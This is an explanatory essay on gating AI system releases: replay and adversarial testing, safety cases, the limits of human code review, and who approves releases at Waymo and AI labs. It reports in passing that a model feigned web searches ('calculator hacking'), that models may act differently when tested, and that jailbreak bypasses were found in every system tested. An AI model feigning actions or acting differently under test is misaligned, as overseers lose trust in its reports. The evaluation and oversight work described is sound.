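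There is little evidence for these gates beyond their designers' examples. A consulting firm uses AGO with clients, but the only tests Zeloni and colleagues have published are of its graders on public data and its statistical part in simulation. The bank pilot covered three workflows and produced results for two. It recorded no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the bank could not apply the method's rule of judging each measure by the cautious end of its interval. Kolli and colleagues had full reference answers for only ten of their 50 questions, and say their method is not a validated release policy. None of this work has shown that a gate reduces the number of bad releases. The rule against approving a release when evidence is missing needs less proof than the rest, because its main downside is the time it takes reviewers.

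### What each kind of evidence can show

Developers can make tests resemble real use by replaying past traffic. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted the bad answers to forecast how often they would occur after release. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of these replays as tests, the same share as for real conversations.

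Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and a set of deliberately hard prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming no change. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error arose mainly because the replay software differed from the live system.

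Replay also misses very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New features may attract uses that old conversations don't contain. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the agent's tools, with access to the code and records of earlier tool use. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation about half the time, as it would by guessing.

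In *adversarial testing*, people or programs try to make the system fail. A successful attack proves that a fault exists but is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will meet it. When attacks fail, the result mainly shows how much effort an attacker would need. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Results from hard prompts can also make ordinary use look safer than it is. OpenAI's hard prompts produced no extremist content from either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, yet the rate in real conversations rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers.

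Outside evaluation reduces the risk that people who want to release a system will test it too gently or interpret the results too favorably. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment. But outside evaluators usually see less data than the developer does. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. Outside evaluation therefore works best when evaluators check the developer's evidence and have access to the same data.

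*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the medical chatbot, the main claim might be that the new version gives harmful advice less than once in 10,000 answers, and the evidence might be 30,000 clean replays. The argument would then have to justify four assumptions that a test score alone leaves unstated: that the replays resemble future use, that they are independent, that the grader catches the failures, and that the model does not behave differently when tested.

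Other safety-critical industries already use such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation during training, before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case adds no evidence of its own. If the chatbot's four assumptions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%, and running more replays would not change that.

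## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Most organisations require a person to approve a release, however good its test results are. Approval makes the release safer only if reviewers notice faults that the tests missed and somebody acts on the warning. Suppose 4% of the changes that reach review contain a serious fault, reviewers notice half of these faults, and managers act on four warnings out of five. Of the 40 faulty changes in every 1,000, review stops 16 (40 × 0.5 × 0.8) and lets 24 through. Few organisations know any of these rates for their own reviewers. The best evidence comes from *code review*, in which one programmer reads another's change before it joins the main program.

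### What code reviewers notice

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft, partly by surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but their comments dealt with defects less often than they expected. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can later read and change the code. Beller and colleagues put the split at 25% functional problems and 75% maintainability, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025). Only about 1% of comments deal with security, according to *A Roadmap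 on Modern Code Review* (2024).

The Microsoft paper's title claims more than its figures show. As noted in a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, the share of comments about defects differs from the share of defects that reviewers find. If a review drew four comments, and each had an independent 15% chance of pointing to a defect, then 1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48% of reviews would find at least one defect.

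Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects existed. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) uses records from a training method in which programmers review their own work and log their defects, including those found later. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Careful review therefore catches many defects but also misses many, even when reviewers wrote the code themselves.

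Many reviews are less careful. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7% of proposed changes drew no comments and 18% drew a "looks good to me". A lack of comments may mean the change was sound, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the reviewer read it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that even after a useful comment, a developer may fix the problem only partly, or undo the fix in a later revision.

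Some faults also lie outside the material under review. At CrowdStrike, for example, the error was in older code, not in the file that triggered it. Reviewers cannot read new model weights as they would code, so they depend on test results and conversations with the model. They may well catch a smaller share of faults than code reviewers do.

### Size, speed and familiarity

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a study of code review at Cisco that the software company Smart Bear finished in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of changes to a teleconferencing program. They found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. Reviewers who read faster than 400–500 lines an hour also found fewer. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the article suggests, the reviewer "isn't actually looking at the code at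 all". It recommends limiting each review to 200 lines, or 400 at most, and to 60–90 minutes at a stretch.

Smart Bear sold the tool that Cisco's developers used, and the study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so the number they missed is unknown. Large changes may contain more routine code, with fewer defects per line, and people may read easy code faster. Kemerer and Paulk addressed part of this problem by controlling for differences in ability and other factors, and still found that reading speed mattered. At Microsoft, the share of useful comments began to fall once a change touched 20 or more files.

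Reviewers' familiarity with the code also matters. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the person who made the change considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. An organisation that picks whichever reviewer is free gives up much of that gain.

### Automation bias and Green's argument

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, or to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of faults and an automatic checker finds 70%. If they work independently, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%. If the reviewer looks only at what the checker flagged, the two find at most 70%, and less if the reviewer wrongly dismisses some warnings.

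*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one unchecked error leads to others. An AI agent links a small visual change to an unrelated problem report, and the programmer approves the link without reading it. Other agents then summarise the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. The paper also cites a study in which developers eventually kept only 52% of the AI suggestions they received, and often noticed bad suggestions only after accepting them.

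Ben Green (2021) made a broader case against relying on human oversight after surveying 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, partly because of automation bias, and that training helps only to a limited extent. He also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because a promise of human oversight gives false reassurance. This makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and for the agency and its supplier to avoid blame when the algorithm hurts someone.

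Most of this concerns people who check individual decisions, such as a bank clerk who reviews every refused loan, so it applies only partly to someone who reviews a new version before release. But Green's remedy amounts to a release review. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

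Imperfect oversight still catches some errors, so removing it would make things worse if the agency kept using the same algorithm. But Green is concerned that the agency might not have adopted the algorithm without the promise of oversight. In that case, a weak reviewer can leave people worse off than they would have been with no reviewer and no algorithm. His argument has had little effect on policy. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a "human in the loop" as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government.

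### Approval by an outside board

Many companies send changes to a *change advisory board*, a committee from outside the team that wrote them. DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, found that approval by such a board or by a senior manager slowed delivery. Its *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on the 2019 survey, reports no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The book *Accelerate* (2018) had reached the same conclusion from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software.

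DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. The Cisco study suggests that reviewers also find a smaller share of the defects in a large batch.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys like these. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes set up boards after a run of failed releases. Suppose such a company's new board cuts its failure rate from 20% to 15%. If companies without boards also have a rate of 15%, the survey will show no difference, even though the board prevented a quarter of the failures. According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on *Accelerate*, teams with no approval process also performed better than those with outside approval. The survey is therefore poor evidence that review by colleagues prevents failures, though people often use it that way.

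The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) draws on records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the 68,000 that firms classed as major. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year.

The high approval rate alone proves little. Only 3.8% of major changes went wrong, so a board that foresaw every failure would have needed to reject only another 3.8% of them. Major changes are also riskier to begin with. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying. The average firm in the sample made roughly 2,300 major changes, about 90 of which caused incidents. If a firm whose board rejected nothing was typical, the board approved all of the changes that caused incidents, although it may have persuaded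 some teams to repair or withdraw other changes before the vote.

The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board was not. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that the problem is giving every change the same outside approval.

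### When independence is worth the delay

DORA measures how often changes fail and how quickly teams restore service. These measures suit a website that someone can repair in an hour, but they don't account for how severe a failure is. Knight Capital's release counts as one failure, the same as a broken button, and restoration time doesn't apply when a failure kills someone.

Whether a change needs an independent reviewer therefore depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose the review costs $20,000 in staff time and delay, the change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, and the reviewer would catch one such fault in five. The review pays for itself if the fault would cost more than 20,000 / (0.01 × 0.2) = $10 million. Most website edits put far less than that at risk, but Knight lost over $460 million. The notes on *Accelerate* report no significant link between performance and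 a rule that only high-risk changes need outside approval, so the surveys give little reason to think such a rule hurts performance. DORA recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and would leave trade-offs between speed and business risk to boards.

Independent reviewers also help because colleagues tend to miss the same things. Suppose a release contains 100 faults, and nobody on the team can see 30 of them because they follow from an assumption the whole team shares. One team member finds 60 of the other 70. A second, equally good team member would find about 9 of the 10 visible faults that remain, bringing the total to about 69. A less skilled outsider, who finds only 40% of faults but of every kind, would add more, catching 16 of the 40 that the first reviewer missed and bringing the total to 76. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was a shared assumption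 of this kind.

An outside reviewer still has to understand the change. DORA warns that members of a distant board may not understand it, and at Microsoft only a third of newcomers' review comments were useful. A sensible arrangement is for the same outside reviewer to cover a system for several releases in a row and report to a manager who gains nothing from an early launch.

### More changes than people can read

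AI assistants let programmers produce changes faster than their colleagues can read them. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent on reviewing, which covers 2,400 lines at 400 lines an hour. If AI raises each reviewer's load to 6,000 lines a week, they must either spend 15 hours reviewing or read 1,000 lines an hour, the speed at which, according to the Cisco study, it is no longer credible that reviewers are reading the code.

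Many reviewers have turned to AI for help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers use it to understand changes, draft comments and decide where to look first. Those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, but it may still save time, since the heaviest users may be the ones with the most to review. Of the developers surveyed, 46% worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower.

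Shallow reviewing may also make later reviews worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a loop in which people who skim AI-written code get less practice at reviewing and understand less of the program when the next change arrives. This account is based on practitioners' written opinions, not measurements, but it fits the Microsoft finding that reviewers improve by working repeatedly on the same code.

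Entropic Thoughts suggests reviewing the most important 300 lines per developer each day and leaving the rest unreviewed. This is better than skimming everything, as long as someone other than the code's author decides which lines are important. The three levels of review described earlier serve the same purpose.

### Amazon, March 2026

In early March 2026, some customers couldn't check out or see prices on Amazon's shopping site and app. The tracking service Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed.

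The Financial Times, citing internal documents and emails, reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about several outages. A briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" over some months, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

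Amazon denied that any such rule existed. It called the meeting a regular weekly review and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that an engineer in that incident had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the sign-off rule as fact. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

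The disputed rule might not have prevented even the incident that Amazon described. A senior engineer reviewing the change would have seen the code or command, which may have looked reasonable, but not the old wiki page it was based on. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask where the engineer's information came from and how recent it was. A rule for AI-assisted changes also depends on engineers reporting that they used AI, and it would add work for the people with the least spare time.

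### AI as a reviewer

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, partly because human reviewers rarely find deep logic errors. This weakness alone doesn't show that agents do better. An organisation that lets an AI reviewer approve or block changes needs to know how many faults that reviewer catches and how many sound changes it wrongly flags.

Many evaluations of AI code review now count how many of the human reviewers' comments an AI reproduces, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. About three-quarters of human comments concern maintainability, so an AI could score about 75% without finding one functional defect. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) instead uses defects from real project histories, which better tests whether an AI would catch the faults that matter.

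A reviewer with a high catch rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 32 faulty changes and 96 sound ones, so three out of four warnings are wrong. If the AI can block releases, it holds up those 96 sound changes, and if it can approve them, the eight faulty changes it missed go out without a person reading them. A reasonable policy would let the AI approve routine changes that are easy to reverse and send its warnings about all other changes to a person.

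False alarms can also lead people to ignore a tool. One developer quoted in *Level Up!* said that early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people would ignore it. For this reason, some teams reduced what their bots could do.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports error rates for a different kind of automatic gate, a program that applies fixed rules to each action an AI agent proposes, such as deploying software, and then allows it, denies it or sends it to a person. Unfamiliar actions and those with missing evidence go to a person. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the program was right 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Its errors, about 670 in total, were all of other kinds, such as sending a harmless action to review.

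The result is less impressive outside the synthetic cases. On 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, two people working independently agreed on every decision. The rule-based gates were more cautious than these people, and a language model came closer to their judgement. Fixed rules may therefore prevent dangerous approvals but create more work for human reviewers, who are already short of time.

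Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also argue that the component that proposes an action should not certify it. By the same reasoning, two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two independent reviewers, because they may miss the same errors. Combining human and automated review doesn't guarantee independence either, since both missed the Claude Code memory bug.

### How good the reviewers have to be

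Companies often justify releasing an AI agent by promising that people will check its doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the quality of those checks. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level, and a rule accepted the more confident answers and sent the rest to human review.

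If the rule accepts a share *c* of the answers, a fraction *a* of these are right, and reviewers resolve a fraction *h* of the others correctly, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

For Claude Sonnet 5, the rule accepted 70.4% of answers, and about 84% of those were right. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, an *h* of 90%, which gives a reliability of 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 86%.

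Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% and required the cautious end of the estimate to reach it. At the assumed 90%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a person. When the researchers lowered the assumption to 80%, all 16 qualified, but nine did so only by sending every case to a person, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. Across 31 targets, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target also qualified only by sending every case to a person. The systems' answers were identical under both assumptions.

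The study also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. Reviewers had to be right 66% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. An approver can compare these figures with the actual accuracy of the people who will do the reviews. However, a single value of *h* may overstate reviewers' accuracy, because the rule sends them the harder cases and they have less time for each case as their workload grows.

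An organisation can measure *h* by mixing cases with known answers in with the ordinary ones reviewers see. For release reviews, it can use past changes that later failed. It needs a fair number of these cases because a small sample leaves *h* uncertain. If reviewers catch 27 out of 30 planted faults, their measured rate is 90%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 76%. In the clinical study, a gap that large in *h* is enough to determine whether the system handles most cases alone or none.

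### What a reviewer needs

Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change is the key part of reviewing, so the material that reviewers receive matters a great deal. A review file for an update to the medical chatbot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary of the difference | Two new lines in the system prompt tell the chatbot to suggest home treatment before a doctor. A comparison of the full text that reaches the model shows no other change. |
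| Changed decisions | In 10,000 replayed questions, 140 answers no longer recommend a doctor and 30 newly do. All 170 are attached. |
| Checks run | Each test, its pass mark and its result on this exact version, with missing results listed |
| Sources and assumptions | The medical guidance behind the new lines, its date, and any advice that came from an AI tool |
| Rollback plan | Who can restore the old prompt, how long it took in the last rehearsal, and which harms it would not undo |
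| Open concerns | Each objection so far, with evidence that the final version resolves it |

The list of changed decisions comes from an idea in Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' *VeriWeave Govern*, which compares the actions that old and new rules would allow, review or deny. For the chatbot, the list matters more than the two edited lines of the prompt, because a doctor can judge 140 answers but can hardly predict them from the prompt's wording. *VeriWeave Govern* also requires specific kinds of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one missing approval.

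Whoever makes a change should write its summary. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors added notes for the reviewer before the review, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had corrected their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. According to AgileConnection, a check of 300 such reviews clearly favoured the first explanation, since reviewers often argued with the notes and looked beyond them. An AI-written summary probably loses this benefit because the author no longer has to explain the change, and it may contain errors that the author approves without noticing.

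The more a system is allowed to do, the more its file should contain. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) review research on AI agents that run computer networks and cloud services, and propose that each increase in an agent's authority should bring stricter requirements for evidence, independent checks, rollback and record-keeping. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change settings themselves, whose mistakes do more damage.

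A reviewer who has only ten minutes can make little use of even a complete file. According to the Cisco figures, a 400-line change takes about an hour to review. The 170 chatbot answers would take nearly three hours at a minute each. A manager who can't spare that time can make the release smaller or postpone it.

Reviewers also need the power to stop a release, or at least to hold it until someone with authority answers their objection in writing. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. An organisation cannot fairly blame reviewers for a release they had no power to stop.

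## Who approves a release and who answers for it

A reviewer's objection can stop a bad release only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. An organisation needs to settle who that is before a release candidate is ready. Otherwise, it may discover after a failure that none of the people who contributed to the release actually decided on it, or that the blame has fallen on whoever was closest to the failure.

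### Many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*: so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. No single person was behind all the failures involved. Programmers had left errors in the machine's code, engineers had dropped the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and the manufacturer at first dismissed the hospitals' reports.

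Knight Capital's loss likewise followed separate lapses over seven years: the moved counter, the reused flag, the missed server and the unread emails. Almost any one of the people involved could have prevented the loss, and each could reasonably have expected someone else to do so.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed to the problem. He allowed two main excuses, ignorance and compulsion, so people are less to blame if they could not reasonably have known what would happen or had no real choice. He rejected two common alternatives. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything blames them for things they could not have known, and it soon becomes a ritual. Holding the whole organisation responsible blames nobody in particular.

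### The moral crumple zone

It can also be too easy to blame one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

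One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious mistakes, but explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out the designers and managers who had put them in that position.

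Release approvals can also create crumple zones. Suppose a company requires a senior engineer to sign every AI-assisted change, a rule that the Financial Times attributed to Amazon and Amazon denied. If managers send the engineer 40 changes a day and set the launch dates, the engineer controls very little, but their signature is on the form when a release fails. The signature requirement solves the problem of many hands, but it makes the wrong person answerable.

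### What the decision-maker needs

Thompson's two excuses suggest how to choose the right one. The approver should be someone who could not honestly claim afterwards that they did not know or had no choice. This leads to four requirements:

1. The organisation names the decision-maker before it sees the results. If a board decides, it records how each member voted.
2. The decision-maker receives the test reports, a list of missing results and any objections in the objectors' own words, as well as a summary.
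3. The decision-maker can refuse, postpone or narrow the release without asking permission from someone who wants it to go ahead.
4. The decision-maker has time to read the material, and the launch date can move if they need longer.

The last requirement limits how many releases one person can approve. Google has reported up to 70 launches a week. An executive who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but approving them would have about 34 minutes for each. A large organisation therefore has to leave routine changes to less senior staff and reserve its senior approvers for changes that could do serious harm.

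If someone more senior would simply sign when the named approver refused on the day before launch, the senior person is the real decision-maker and should be named on the form.

### Waymo's approval process

Waymo has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a company approves new versions of an automated system. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* lists the changes that call for the full analysis: safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and new types of vehicle. The review uses twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues define them at length, but each comes down to a question or two:

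| Criterion | What the review asks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Which malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuses could cause harm, and has the company dealt with them? |
| Cybersecurity | How hard would an attack be, and how much harm could it do? |
| Verification and validation | Has each requirement passed its test, and how risky are the failures? |
| Collision avoidance testing | When another road user causes a conflict, does the car do as well as a reference driver? |
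| Predicted collision risk | How do predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, compare with a human benchmark? |
| Impeded progress | How often will the car stop, slow down or get stranded where it shouldn't? |
| Rules of the road | How well will it obey traffic rules? |
| Vulnerable road users | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? |
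| High severity | How does it perform in situations that could badly injure someone, and which of these has the company not yet found? |
| Conservative severity estimates | What is the worst that each reported bug could plausibly do? |
| Risk management | Has someone reviewed every risk that remains above "very low"? |
| Field safety | Can staff spot a new danger on the road and suspend the service? |

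Some of these criteria measure the company's work as well as the car's driving. For example, a low risk estimate means little if engineers have analysed only half the hazards, so the system safety criterion also tracks how much of the analysis they have finished.

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who runs the method behind it. Before a release, the owner recommends a target. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns these recommendations into guidance, which the Safety Board approves or alters. Once a candidate is ready, its results also go through the committee to the board, and each owner presents a report on the day of the review. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, so they do not have to rely on the committee's summary.

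New criteria are informative at first and become formal only after a trial period. Separate reviews check whether the company's operations and its incident response are ready for the release.

A different team, led by certified safety experts who neither developed nor ran the twelve methods, writes the safety case for this whole process. The methods' owners check that the team has described their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues explain that the teams are separate because people who test their own method are more likely to look for evidence that it works.

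Favarò and colleagues also state, in a footnote, that no criterion dominates the others or has formal priority in blocking a release. An owner whose criterion fails can therefore warn the board but has no automatic veto. This prevents twelve separate criteria from together blocking many good versions, but it leaves a great deal to the board's judgement. An outsider cannot tell whether the board has ever accepted a poor result on cyclists because the car did well on everything else.

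The paper omits the numbers, which would help, and its high-severity criterion has the letter X in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and its regulators must first agree on which metrics to use. Waymo has explained elsewhere how it sets some of its targets. The need for agreement is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard, but a weaker reason not to publish Waymo's own pass marks, since the company already uses them.

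As described, the process meets the requirements for information and authority well. It is weaker on naming the accountable party, which is a board whose members the paper does not identify. The process also sets no minimum time for the board to study the reports. Everyone involved, including the independent reviewers, works for Waymo.

### The AI laboratories

OpenAI also separates advising on a release from approving it. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a powerful new model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A board committee oversees these decisions.

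That committee has become more independent. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would have been overseeing his own decisions. In September 2024 the company made it an independent committee without him and gave it, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee now belongs to, has since added Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating AI models for the US government.

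The committee has real authority, but it gets much of its information from the executives it oversees, who brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It also meets regularly with the company's safety staff, which helps only if those staff feel free to contradict what the executives say.

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It requires the written justification of accepted risks described earlier, and it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. A regulator can therefore learn from the framework which company to contact, but not which person accepted the risk.

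OpenAI also uses it for only four kinds of severe risk, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, and most of the faulty releases described so far, including Grok's praise of Hitler, would not obviously qualify. The most elaborate decision structures therefore cover the rarest harms, and a company must decide separately who approves an ordinary update.

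In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. That executive can settle disputes between research and safety quickly, but is responsible for both producing the model and judging it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

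Anthropic has come closer to naming individuals. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The policy did not require either body's consent. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

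Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability only if "the appropriate corporate governance function" found the model's safety case adequate. It listed three internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response to such a model, but did not name an individual.

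| | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model, with internal and external experts | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| **Who can overrule** | The board and its safety committee, which can delay a release | The board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified |
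| **What outsiders can see** | Reports on each major model and edited reports by outside assessors | Reports on models and risks, and edited reports by outside assessors | Reports on models |

Outsiders' view of a release depends on whether the company publishes what it has promised. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and might have broken California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

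### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Previously, outside evaluators mostly worked with what a company chose to send them. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the best internal models of the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

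Anthropic went furthest when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on October 15 (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company wanted outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it did, and to publish conclusions about evidence it could not release itself. As a condition of independence, it said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

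Anthropic can still redact the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, much of which METR itself found to have several plausible interpretations.

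OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, have six weeks to review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

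Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

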